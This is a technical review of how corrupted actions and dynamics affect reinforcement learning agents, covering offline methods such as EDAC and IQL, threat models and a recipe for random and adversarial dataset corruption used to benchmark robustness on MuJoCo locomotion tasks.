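# Action and dynamics corruption in reinforcement learning: random, adversarial and mixed attacks, and how robustness is measured

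## Reinforcement learning, actions and dynamics

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from reward which actions to take. Its experience consists of the situation it was in, the action it took, the reward it received and the situation that followed. Any of these can be corrupted. Action corruption changes the action, either in the stored record or on its way to the motors. Dynamics corruption changes the situation that follows the action, either in the record or by changing the environment itself.

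Walker2d is a simulated two-legged robot. At every step, its controller sets six torques between −1 and 1, one each for the thigh, lower leg and foot on either side (Farama Foundation, *Walker2D*). *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) includes, among many other tests, one that corrupts a log of many thousands of steps recorded while an earlier controller was training. The test changes a random 30% of the steps, shifting each logged torque in them by a random amount of up to one standard deviation of that torque over the whole log. The rest of the record stays the same, so the corrupted steps show the robot's true posture before and after torques that it never applied. A learning algorithm trains on this log without being told which steps are corrupted, and the resulting controller then runs in the ordinary simulator.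 The test measures how much walking ability the algorithm still gets from the corrupted log, compared with what it would have got from the intact one.

Other tests falsify the next posture recorded in the log, choose changes that do as much harm as possible, or leave the log unchanged and disturb the trained controller while it runs. These tests also measure how much performance drops for a given amount of disturbance.

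### The decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process, written as a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$ together with a distribution $\rho_0$ of starting states. Its parts, with Walker2d as the example, are these:

- A state $s \in S$ describes the situation. In Walker2d it is 17 numbers, the positions and velocities of the parts of the body.
- An action $a \in A$ is what the agent does: here, the six torques.
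- The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number that the agent receives at each step. Walker2d's includes a term for forward speed and a small deduction for large torques.
- The transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$. "Dynamics" is another name for it. "Markov" means that $s'$ depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later ones counting for less:

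$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues use 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Most algorithms get there by estimating one or both of two value functions:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

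$V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the policy $\pi$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. The advantage is the difference $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which measures how much better $a$ is than what the policy does on average in that state.

A recorded step, or transition, $(s, a, r, s')$ supplies one sample of the right-hand side of the formula for $Q$, namely $r + \gamma V(s')$, which is called the Q-target. False actions and false next states may do different kinds of damage. A false $a$ pairs a correct target with an action that was not taken, whereas a false $s'$ pairs the correct action with a wrong target. Either error can spread to the targets of earlier steps, because those targets depend on the values of the states that follow.

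### Learning online and learning from a log

An online learner acts in its environment while it learns. Many online methods store past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from both old and new ones, but they continue to collect data. An offline learner has a fixed dataset and no access to the environment. The data were produced by another policy, called the behaviour policy, and the learner usually has no description of it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) mentions robotics and logistics as fields where exploring with an untrained policy is costly or dangerous but past data exist.

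The main difficulty in offline reinforcement learning is estimating the value of actions that the data do not cover. Ordinary Q-learning trains $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, where the maximum is over every possible action in $s'$, including those absent from the data. The neural network's estimates for these absent actions are sometimes too high by chance, and the maximum tends to select the overestimates. An online agent would soon try an overestimated action, receive a poor reward and correct its estimate, but an offline agent cannot try it, so the error persists and spreads to the targets of earlier states.

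The effect can ruin performance. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) reports results for soft actor-critic (SAC), a strong online method, trained offline on recordings of a half-trained agent's practice. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, SAC scored −0.4 on Walker2d, 0.8 on the running robot HalfCheetah and 7.4 on the one-legged Hopper. Copying the recorded actions scored 20.3, 37.6 and 16.6, respectively.

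### Cloning, pessimism and weighted imitation

That simple copying is behaviour cloning (BC). It treats the dataset as a supervised learning problem, with states as inputs and actions as the answers, and minimises

$$L_{BC} = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $D$ is the dataset. BC cannot overrate an uncovered action because it does not estimate values at all. The price is that it copies the clumsy steps as faithfully as the good ones. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) nevertheless recommends it as a baseline for every offline problem, and in corruption tests it has a further use. BC reads only $s$ and $a$, so false rewards and false next states cannot touch it. The results of Yang and colleagues show this directly: on Walker2d, BC scores 16.0 whether they corrupt the rewards or the next states, and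 whether the corruption is random or adversarial.

Pessimistic methods do estimate values but mark down the uncertain ones. EDAC, the ensemble-diversified actor-critic of An and colleagues, trains $N$ Q-networks from different random starting weights. For each recorded next state it draws an action $a'$ from the current policy and computes one target for all the networks:

$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q_j(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\Big).$$

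The term with $\alpha$, inherited from SAC, rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. Taking the minimum makes the value estimates pessimistic where data are missing. Training pulls all the networks towards the same values on recorded actions, but they disagree on other actions, so the lowest estimate there falls well below the average. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the expected minimum is about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean for two networks, 1.5 for ten and 3 for 500. The policy shifts towards actions whose lowest estimate is high.

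Using the minimum alone, which An and colleagues call SAC-N, sometimes required a very large ensemble, including 500 networks on one Hopper dataset. They found that the networks' gradients with respect to the action tended to align. All the networks then agreed along some directions away from the data, and the penalty vanished there. EDAC adds a loss term that makes the gradients less aligned, which reduced the number of networks needed on the Hopper tasks to below 50. It scored 87.1, 61.3 and 101.0 on the three recordings on which plain SAC had failed.

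Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, object to giving all the networks the same pessimistic target. They proved that, for infinitely wide networks, a shared target built from the mean minus the standard deviation can turn the intended penalty into a bonus. This reversal occurred in 221 of 1,000 simulated toy problems. Their method, MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients), gives each network $i$ its own target, $r + \gamma Q_i(s',a')$. It applies pessimism only in the policy update, which maximises the ensemble's mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation. The practical gain is less clear on locomotion data. With four networks, a shared minimum did as well as MSG. With 64, the shared minimum's performance dropped markedly on seven of twelve datasets, whereas An and colleagues had obtained their best Hopper results using a shared minimum with hundreds of networks.

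MSG can also add a term from CQL (*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). This term lowers the estimated values of actions that the policy favours and raises those of recorded actions, so that the estimates form a lower bound on the policy's true value. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest this extra caution for Hopper and Walker2d, whose dynamics they call chaotic because a small deviation can have severe consequences.

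Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov and colleagues, takes a different way round the problem. It never evaluates an action outside the dataset. Three losses do the work, and the first trains $V$:

$$L_V(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[L_2^\tau\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - V_\psi(s)\big)\big], \qquad L_2^\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2.$$

This is a squared error with unequal weights, and the value of $V$ that minimizes it is called an expectile. At $\tau = 0.7$, the usual setting, the loss penalizes an estimate that is too low 7/3 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. If the data hold two actions for a state, equally often, with values 0 and 10, this loss sets $V$ to 7, whereas an ordinary squared error would set it to 5. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches 10, the value of the best recorded action. $V$ thus estimates what a better-than-average choice among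 the recorded actions is worth.

$$L_Q(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\big[\big(r + \gamma V_\psi(s') - Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2\big]$$

This loss trains $Q$ to predict the Q-target. The squared error is symmetric, so $Q$ learns the average target. An upper expectile of the targets would reward mediocre actions that happened to lead to good states. Averaging removes that luck, so that only the choice of action is optimistic. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) lists randomness in the environment among the properties that its benchmark does not explore in depth, so clean locomotion data contain few such lucky transitions, though a corrupted next state can create them artificially.

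$$L_\pi(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\exp\big(\beta\,(Q_\theta(s,a) - V_\psi(s))\big)\,\log \pi_\phi(a \mid s)\big]$$

The last loss is behaviour cloning with a weight on every example that grows exponentially with the advantage, hence the name weighted imitation. At $\beta = 0$ all weights are equal, which gives BC. At $\beta = 3$, which Yang and colleagues use, an action whose advantage is higher by 1 counts about 20 times as much. (Kostrikov and colleagues omit the minus sign; *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) gives the expression as a loss to minimise, as here.) The policy does not affect $V$ or $Q$. In practice IQL trains two Q-networks and uses the smaller value in $L_V$ and $L_\pi$, so it has a little of the ensembles' pessimism.

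Both families are still in use. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on SAC-N and EDAC, and *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) takes its value estimates from IQL.

For corruption tests, what matters most is which parts of a transition each learner uses, and where:

| Learner | To train the values | To train the policy |
|---|---|---|
| BC | no value function | $s$, $a$ |
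| EDAC, MSG, CQL | $s$, $a$, $r$, $s'$ | $s$ only; the actions come from the policy itself |
| IQL | $s$, $a$ for $V$; $s$, $a$, $r$, $s'$ for $Q$ | $s$, $a$, weighted by the advantage |

BC and IQL train their policies to copy the recorded actions. EDAC does not, so a corrupted action affects its policy only through the Q-networks. Next states affect IQL's policy only through the weights given to the copied actions, whereas EDAC and MSG train their policies solely on value estimates that depend on next states.

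### The locomotion tasks and their datasets

MuJoCo is a physics simulator for jointed bodies, and three of its tasks, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, recur throughout this field. In each, a two-dimensional figure has to move forward. Gym's *Half Cheetah* page describes a body with nine links and eight joints, for which the agent sets six torques and observes 17 numbers. Hopper has one leg and three torques, and Walker2d adds a second leg so that the figure can walk. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. In Walker2d it ends early if the torso's height leaves its permitted range or the torso tilts by more than one radian, and Hopper has a similar rule. HalfCheetah has no such rule, so its episodes continue after a stumble that could end a Hopper or Walker2d episode and forfeit all the reward from the remaining steps.

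The usual datasets for these tasks come from D4RL, which Fu and colleagues published as a common benchmark for offline learning. For the "medium" dataset, they trained a SAC agent online, stopped it early at roughly a third of expert performance, and recorded a million steps of its behavior. The "random" dataset comes from an untrained policy, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data in equal parts. "Medium-replay" holds everything in the agent's replay buffer from the start of training until it reached medium skill. It is much smaller, with 100,930 transitions for Walker2d, 101,000 for HalfCheetah and 200,920 for Hopper in the first release.

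Yang and colleagues used medium-replay data for their main corruption experiments because they consider data from an agent still in training closer to real conditions. They used version 2 of the files, which differ in size from the first release, so anyone repeating such a test should check the version before comparing scores. The library described in *Minari* (2026) now hosts 31 D4RL datasets and the scripts that generated them, so a tester can produce a variant with a different policy or random seed.

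## Choosing what is attacked, when, by whom and how strongly

A claim that an agent is robust means little without a threat model that specifies what part of the agent's experience changes, when it changes, who or what chooses the change, and how large it can be. Two benchmarks from 2026 differ widely in what they change. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents a "unified" library for adversarial testing and reports results for 192 combinations of attack and defence. Every attack in it disturbs what the agent observes, so the scores do not measure robustness to corrupted actions or dynamics. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) disturbs dynamics, observations, actions, rewards, timing and the meaning of the scene. In its tests, the kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it performed best, so testers should start from the situation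 the agent will face.

### The element: action or dynamics

Action corruption and dynamics corruption can each affect either the recorded data alone or the world itself. When dynamics corruption affects the world, for example, the floor may be slippery or one of the agent's legs may have become heavier.

The two real-world forms overlap. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, that changing an executed action also changes the transition function the agent faces. If a fault reverses every command, the agent is in an environment where pushing forward moves it backward.

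Action and dynamics attacks are still worth distinguishing, mainly because they differ in which outcomes they can cause. An attacker who controls only the action can cause only outcomes that some permitted action would have caused. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) therefore describes this attacker as weaker than one who can rewrite the environment. The tester's workload also differs, because disturbing an action means editing a vector before it enters the simulator, whereas disturbing the dynamics means modifying the simulator itself.

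Schott and colleagues explain that a false observation at run time affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision. A change in the dynamics, by contrast, moves the system to a different state whatever the agent decides, and every later step follows from that state.

### The moment: before, during or after learning

Corruption can enter at four moments:

- **The stored dataset.** The corruption is complete before learning starts, as in the tests of Yang and colleagues.
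- **The online buffer.** He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, study agents that learn from a log first and then continue online. The agent's contact with the environment stays clean, but some transitions change on their way into the replay buffer.
- **The live environment during learning.** The attacker of Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, changes the real rewards and transition dynamics while the agent trains. Liu and Lai's attacker replaces the agent's chosen action before the environment receives it.
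- **The finished policy.** The agent has stopped learning and simply acts.

The timing of an attack limits what it can target. Once training is over, the policy no longer learns from logged data, so falsifying that data cannot harm it. An attacker can then only disturb the actions the policy executes, the physics of the environment or the policy's observations.

An attacker is more restricted when the agent learns online than when it learns from a stored dataset. Someone who tampers with a stored dataset can read all of it before deciding what to change. During online learning, the attacker can change only the current data, as Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) note in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, because the agent has not yet produced the rest. Each change also affects which data the agent will collect next.

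The phrase "robust offline reinforcement learning" can refer to robustness against corrupted training data or against disturbances during testing. Yang and colleagues, who corrupt only the training data, observe that most earlier work under that name trained on clean data and introduced disturbances only in testing. Chen and colleagues test the offline methods in *RobustRLlib* in this older way, training them normally, freezing them and then disturbing them, so a good score there is not evidence that a method can learn from corrupted data. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) test both kinds of robustness in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* by training on corrupted data and then disturbing the policy's observations.

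### One transition, corrupted in four ways

In this example, a cart moves along a straight track. Its state is its position, its action is a push between −1 and 1, and each push moves it by that amount, so $s' = s + a$. The reward is the distance it moves forward. The cart is at position 2 and the agent chooses a push of 0.5. The first row of the table shows this step without corruption, and the other four rows each show a different way of corrupting it.

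| Case | What really happens | Transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in the log |
|---|---|---|
| No corruption | The cart moves to 2.5 | (2, 0.5, 0.5, 2.5) |
| Recorded action altered | The cart moves to 2.5 | (2, **−0.5**, 0.5, 2.5) |
| Executed action altered | The motor pushes by −0.5 and the cart moves to 1.5 | (2, −0.5, −0.5, 1.5) if the log holds the executed push |
| Recorded next state altered | The cart moves to 2.5 | (2, 0.5, 0.5, **3.5**) |
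| Physics altered: the wheels slip and halve every push | The cart moves to 2.25 | (2, 0.5, 0.25, 2.25) |

In both cases, the altered record contains a transition that cannot occur on this track. With the false action, a backward push appears to have moved the cart forward. With the false next state, the cart appears to have moved 1.5 but received the reward for 0.5. The cart is unaffected, and its next step still starts from 2.5.

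Altering the executed action or the physics still produces accurate transitions, but for a different action or environment. The transition (2, −0.5, −0.5, 1.5) correctly shows the effect of pushing backward, and (2, 0.5, 0.25, 2.25) correctly shows the effect of pushing on slippery track. The change can still do harm because the cart ends up somewhere else, which affects the rest of the episode. An agent that trains on slippery track may also learn a policy suited to the altered physics rather than the real physics. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze. If someone adds a second piece during training and removes it before the test, the mouse still goes looking for it.

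An exception arises when the logger stores the action the agent chose, as many systems do because they do not measure what the motor did. Altering the executed action then produces the transition (2, 0.5, −0.5, 1.5), which pairs a forward push with a backward movement. Sun and colleagues show that this is the same kind of damage as altering the recorded action. For example, if the agent chooses −0.5 and an attacker changes it to 0.5 on the way to the motor, the agent stores (2, −0.5, 0.5, 2.5), the same transition as in the table's row for an altered recorded action. Before choosing a threat model for a faulty motor, a tester should therefore find out whether the log holds commands or measured movements.

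The argument for the equivalence requires the policy to give every action some chance of being chosen, because an attacker at the motor can create that transition only when the agent chooses −0.5. Sun and colleagues also consider the attack on stored actions trivial to defend against, since an online learner took the actions itself and can notice a change. An offline learner cannot use this defence because it received the log from someone else.

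### Logs stored as whole trajectories

Whether a tester can falsify a next state and leave the rest of the record true depends on how the dataset is stored. If it is stored as a list of separate transitions, each intermediate state appears twice, as $s'$ in one transition and as $s$ in the following one. A tester can then change the first copy from 2.5 to 3.5 without changing the second.

Some learners read whole trajectories instead. Decision Transformer treats control as sequence prediction. Its input is a series of states, actions and "returns-to-go" (the sum of the rewards from each step to the end), and it learns to predict the next action. A trajectory holds each state only once, in the order

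$$s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, a_1, r_1, s_2, \dots$$

Here $s_1$ is both the result of $a_0$ and the state in which the agent chose $a_1$, so changing it in one role changes it in the other. Xu and colleagues therefore count only three independent elements in this format (states, actions and rewards) and do not test corrupted next states separately.

This affects comparisons between the two families of learner. If a tester alters 30% of the states in a trajectory and then cuts it into transitions for a method such as IQL, roughly 51% of the transitions contain at least one false state, because each transition includes two states and only $0.7 \times 0.7 = 49\%$ have both intact. The same nominal rate therefore corrupts more transitions than it would if only next states were altered. If the transitions are still in their original order, anyone can look for false next states by comparing each $s'$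 with the $s$ that follows. Corruption of only one copy of a state is therefore most plausible where the order has been lost or where the fault occurred after the log was split.

### The attacker: chance or intent

Random corruption requires no knowledge of the agent. It may add noise to a recorded number or do something cruder. For example, *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests teams of agents with an attack that has a 30% chance of picking one agent and forcing it to take a random legal action.

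An adversarial attacker looks for the most harmful change, so it needs to predict harm. Sun and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. An omniscient attacker knows the environment's transition function and rewards, the learning algorithm, the agent's past policies and all the data so far. A monitoring attacker knows all of this except the environment. A tapping attacker sees only the data passing between the agent and the environment.

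The more common terms, "white-box" and "black-box", are less exact. Sun and colleagues' white-box attacker knows the learner but not the environment, while Liu and Lai's knows the environment in full. Liu and Lai's black-box attacker starts with no knowledge of either and relies on the states, actions and rewards it observes. In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024), the attacker alters rewards and next states without knowing the learning algorithm, but it needs some information about the environment, which it can gather before or during the attack.

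Attackers who corrupt stored datasets usually train a surrogate agent on the clean data and use its value function to estimate how much harm a change would do. Yang and colleagues use EDAC as the surrogate, and *ADG* (2025), which proposes a way of repairing corrupted datasets, uses IQL. Such an attacker has the whole clean dataset but no access to the learner under test, so the attack's success depends on whether changes that the surrogate rates as harmful also harm that learner. These changes may transfer best to learners built like the surrogate, so an attack designed with EDAC may not fairly compare EDAC with IQL.

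These offline attackers pick transitions at random and optimise only the change made to each, so an "adversarial" score on a corrupted dataset is not a worst case, even for the stated rate and scale. By contrast, Sun and colleagues' attacker also chooses when to act, reserving its attacks for the training iterations in which the policy is easiest to shift. The Wolfpack attack, one of those used in the 2026 study of agent teams, selects both the critical moments and the agents to disturb.

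Attackers can also differ in intent. In most locomotion tests, the attacker wants to lower the return. Other attackers want to teach the agent a particular policy, which Sun and colleagues call targeted poisoning. Rakhsha and colleagues study this aim, as do Liu and Lai, who describe a scheme that makes the agent learn the attacker's policy without affecting the expected reward it receives during training. Measuring return alone can therefore miss this kind of attack.

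### The budget: how much may change

The usual budget for a corrupted dataset consists of the corruption rate $c$, the share of transitions altered, and the corruption scale $\varepsilon$, the largest change in each dimension, measured in standard deviations. The Walker2d test at the start of the report uses a rate of 30% and a scale of 1. He and colleagues set a separate budget for each phase. By default, they corrupt 30% of the stored transitions and each online transition with a probability of 50%, both at a scale of 1.

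Run-time tests more often limit the size of the disturbance with a norm. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a disturbance to the chosen action and bounds the disturbance's $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change in any single component. A bound of 0.1 would let the attacker shift all six of Walker2d's torques by 0.1 at once. The Euclidean length ($\ell_2$ norm) of that change is $0.1\sqrt{6}$, or about 0.24, so an $\ell_2$ bound of 0.1 would be much stricter. A corruption scale of 0.1 is not comparable with either bound, because it is measured in standard deviations, not torque.

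Other budgets limit frequency. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019), an adversary takes control with probability $\alpha$ and performs the worst possible action, however far it is from the one the agent chose. Liu and Lai count the steps at which the attacker changes the action. Sun and colleagues count the training iterations that the attacker corrupts, and also limit the total change within each. One iteration can contain many steps, so the two counts are not directly comparable. Frequency matters even when strength is constant. In *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), disturbing a simulated four-legged robot every 50 steps reduced its reward more than doing so every 100 steps.

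Theory often needs one number for the whole dataset. Yang and colleagues define the cumulative corruption of $N$ transitions as

$$\zeta = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(2\zeta_i + \log \zeta_i'\big).$$

The term $\zeta_i$ bounds how far the false reward and dynamics can shift the expected Q-target at transition $i$, for any value function. The term $\zeta_i'$ bounds the ratio between the action probabilities in the corrupted data and those of the behaviour policy. If the states and actions are clean, $\zeta_i'$ equals 1 and its logarithm adds nothing. By this measure, 1,000 transitions with $\zeta_i = 0.01$ are as corrupt as ten with $\zeta_i = 1$. Under a budget that counts altered transitions, the first dataset would be a hundred times more corrupt. The difference matters for noisy sensors, which may make every transition slightly wrong. The corruption rate is then 100%, although the damage is small.

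Notation doesn't distinguish these budgets, because papers use the same symbols for different quantities. Yang and colleagues use $\varepsilon$ for a change per dimension, while Sun and colleagues use it for a total change per iteration. *ADG* uses $\alpha$ for the corruption scale, but elsewhere $\alpha$ is the probability of an adversary taking over.

### What "mixed" can mean

Papers use "mixed" and similar words for at least three different things.

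In offline work, a mixed attack usually corrupts several elements of one dataset, but the details vary. Yang and colleagues corrupt states, actions, rewards and next states in turn, drawing a fresh 30% of the transitions each time. This leaves only about $0.7^4 = 24\%$ of the transitions intact, so a "30%" attack alters 76% of them, though fewer than 1% have all four elements altered. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) follows the same procedure and adds an adversarial version. The "mixture" in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) also uses separate draws but leaves out the next states, so it does not test robustness to dynamics corruption. At the same rate, it alters about 66% of the transitions. The "full-element" attack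 in *ADG* alters the state, action and reward of the same sampled steps, so at a 30% rate the other 70% of steps keep all three intact. That should suit a defence that finds and repairs bad steps, since the clean ones are far more numerous.

In the second meaning, a mixed attack differs between the offline and online phases. The "random mixed attack" of He and colleagues corrupts next states in the offline dataset, then both rewards and next states in the online buffer. It never changes actions. They also test random corruption of the dataset followed by adversarial corruption online, which mixes kinds of attacker rather than the elements attacked.

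A third kind of mixture is an adversary that acts only some of the time, such as the one that takes control with probability $\alpha$. In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024), attacks on a trained policy either alternate with quiet periods, for instance of 1,000 or 100 steps, or switch on and off at random. Unlike a constant attack, these tests show how an agent performs between attacks as well as during them.

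Attacks similar to the first meaning also exist outside offline learning. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) uses "mixed adversaries" that disturb both the states and the actions of a trained policy. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a "mixed attack" that replaces actions and rewards while several agents learn. Sun and colleagues' "hybrid" attacker switches elements between iterations. None of these attackers alters the physics. The unqualified term "mixed corruption" is best kept for several false elements in one dataset, with a list of those elements and a statement of whether they are corrupted in the same transitions.

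### From real faults to threat models

Chen and colleagues tie each source of disturbance to physical causes. Calibration error and saturation distort actions, while friction, wind and pushes change the dynamics. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example of a malicious cause, a hardware virus in an actuator. For each disturbance, Chen and colleagues specify where it enters, which factor it changes, how it arises, how large it is, how it varies within an episode and which random seed reproduces it. These details are a sensible minimum for any report of a robustness test.

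It is easy to overlook how the disturbance varies over time. The standard random tests draw a new error for each altered transition, and errors that are independent and centred on zero tend to average out in a large dataset. A worn motor is weak in the same way at every step, so more data from it will not remove the error. A constant offset or a reduced gain models such faults more closely than noise does.

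| Situation | What to alter | When | Kind of change | Budget to state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty sensor wrote the training log | Recorded states, with the same error wherever a state appears as a next state | Stored dataset | Random noise, or a constant bias | Share of readings and size of error |
| A sensor fails on a working robot | The agent's observations; actions and dynamics stay true | Finished policy | Random noise, bias or missing readings | Size and duration |
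| A worn actuator collected the training data, and the log holds commands | Executed actions during collection, or recorded actions by the equivalent amount | Stored dataset | Constant loss of force, plus some noise | Loss of force per joint |
| An actuator wears out in service | Executed actions | Finished policy | Constant or slowly growing distortion | Loss of force per joint |
| An intruder controls an actuator | Executed actions | Live learning or finished policy | Adversarial | Norm of each change and number of steps |
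| Someone tampers with stored logs | Recorded actions, recorded next states or both | Stored dataset | Adversarial, with a named surrogate | Rate and scale for each element |
| Storage fails while an agent learns online | Recorded transitions only | Online buffer | Random | Probability per transition and scale |
| The simulator differs from the robot | Physics, such as friction or mass | Finished policy | Fixed for a whole episode | Range of each physical parameter |
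| Wind or collisions push the robot | Physics, through outside forces | Finished policy | Random and intermittent, or adversarial for a hard test | Force, duration and frequency |

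## Corrupting a dataset with random, adversarial and mixed noise

The usual method for corrupting a clean dataset comes from Yang and colleagues. Xu and colleagues use the same formula for random noise, and *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*, which proposes a defence called TRACER, follows the same corruption settings. The method requires a clean dataset of $N$ transitions, a corruption rate $c$, a corruption scale $\varepsilon$, and the standard deviation of each state and action dimension over the whole dataset. In its basic form, it changes one element of each chosen transition, such as the action, and leaves the other three unchanged.

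### Random noise

To corrupt actions at random, the tester picks $cN$ transitions without regard to their contents and replaces the action $a$ in each with

$$\hat a = a + \lambda \odot \sigma_a, \qquad \lambda \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^{d_a}.$$

Here $\sigma_a$ is the vector of standard deviations, $d_a$ is the number of action dimensions, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each dimension has its own draw, so one torque may rise while another falls. Random dynamics corruption does the same to the recorded next state:

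$$\hat s' = s' + \lambda \odot \sigma_{s'}, \qquad \lambda \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^{d_s}.$$

Suppose one recorded torque is 0.2, and the standard deviation of that torque across the dataset is 0.6, about the same as for values spread evenly between −1 and 1. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the false value is equally likely to lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Drawing $\lambda = 0.5$ gives 0.5, and drawing $\lambda = -0.9$ gives −0.34.

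The totals in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) imply that version 2 of the Walker2d medium-replay file holds about 302,000 transitions, so a 30% corruption rate alters about 90,600 of them. This would barely show in summary statistics. Uniform noise at scale 1 has a third of the variance of the clean data, so adding it to 30% of the entries raises the overall variance by 10% and the standard deviation by about 5%.

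### A surrogate to estimate the harm

Adversarial corruption keeps the random choice of $cN$ transitions but picks the false values for their effect, as judged by a surrogate agent trained on the clean data. The EDAC surrogate of Yang and colleagues supplies a policy $\pi_p$ and an ensemble of Q-networks, and the attack uses the ensemble's average as its value function $Q_p$. (EDAC's own training uses the minimum. With the average, one network that happens to be very low has less influence on the attack.)

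For actions, the attacker looks for

$$\hat a = \arg\min_{\tilde a \in B(a)} Q_p(s, \tilde a), \qquad B(a) = \{\tilde a : |\tilde a_j - a_j| \le \varepsilon\, \sigma_{a,j} \text{ for every dimension } j\},$$

and for next states,

$$\hat s' = \arg\min_{\tilde s' \in B(s')} Q_p\big(\tilde s', \pi_p(\tilde s')\big).$$

The set $B$ is a box around the true value. It has the same limits as the random noise, so the false torque in the example must still lie between −0.4 and 0.8.

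The two objectives distort the data in opposite directions. A false action pairs a bad action with the real action's outcome, while a false next state pairs the real action with a bad outcome. For example, if the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the true next state has a value of 100, the Q-target is $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$. If the false next state has a value of 80, the target falls to 80.2.

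Neither objective includes the return of the learned policy, which the attacker presumably cares about. Lowering the value of next states at random makes some recorded actions look worse than they are. An attacker might do as much damage by raising the value of the states that follow poor actions, so that the learner prefers those actions. The recipe doesn't include this attack.

Training the surrogate probably takes most of the computing time. Yang and colleagues report that EDAC took 14.1 seconds per epoch on Hopper, so training it for the 3,000 epochs they use for the learners would take almost 12 hours.

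### Projected gradient descent

Searching the whole box is impractical when a state has 17 dimensions, so the attack moves downhill from a starting point. Projected gradient descent is ordinary gradient descent with a correction after each step that brings the result back inside the permitted set. For a box, the correction is simply to clip each coordinate. Yang and colleagues apply it to an action as follows:

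1. Write the false action as $\hat a = a + z \odot \sigma_a$ and choose a starting vector $z$ with every entry between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of $Q_p(s, a + z \odot \sigma_a)$ with respect to $z$.
3. Move $z$ against the gradient, with a step size of 0.01.
4. Clip every entry of $z$ to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 100 updates, then store $\hat a$ in place of $a$.

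In symbols, one plain gradient update is

$$z \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(z - 0.01\,\nabla_z Q_p(s, a + z \odot \sigma_a),\; -\varepsilon,\; \varepsilon\big).$$

For a next state, $z$ affects both the state that $Q_p$ evaluates and the action that $\pi_p$ chooses there, so the gradient runs through both networks.

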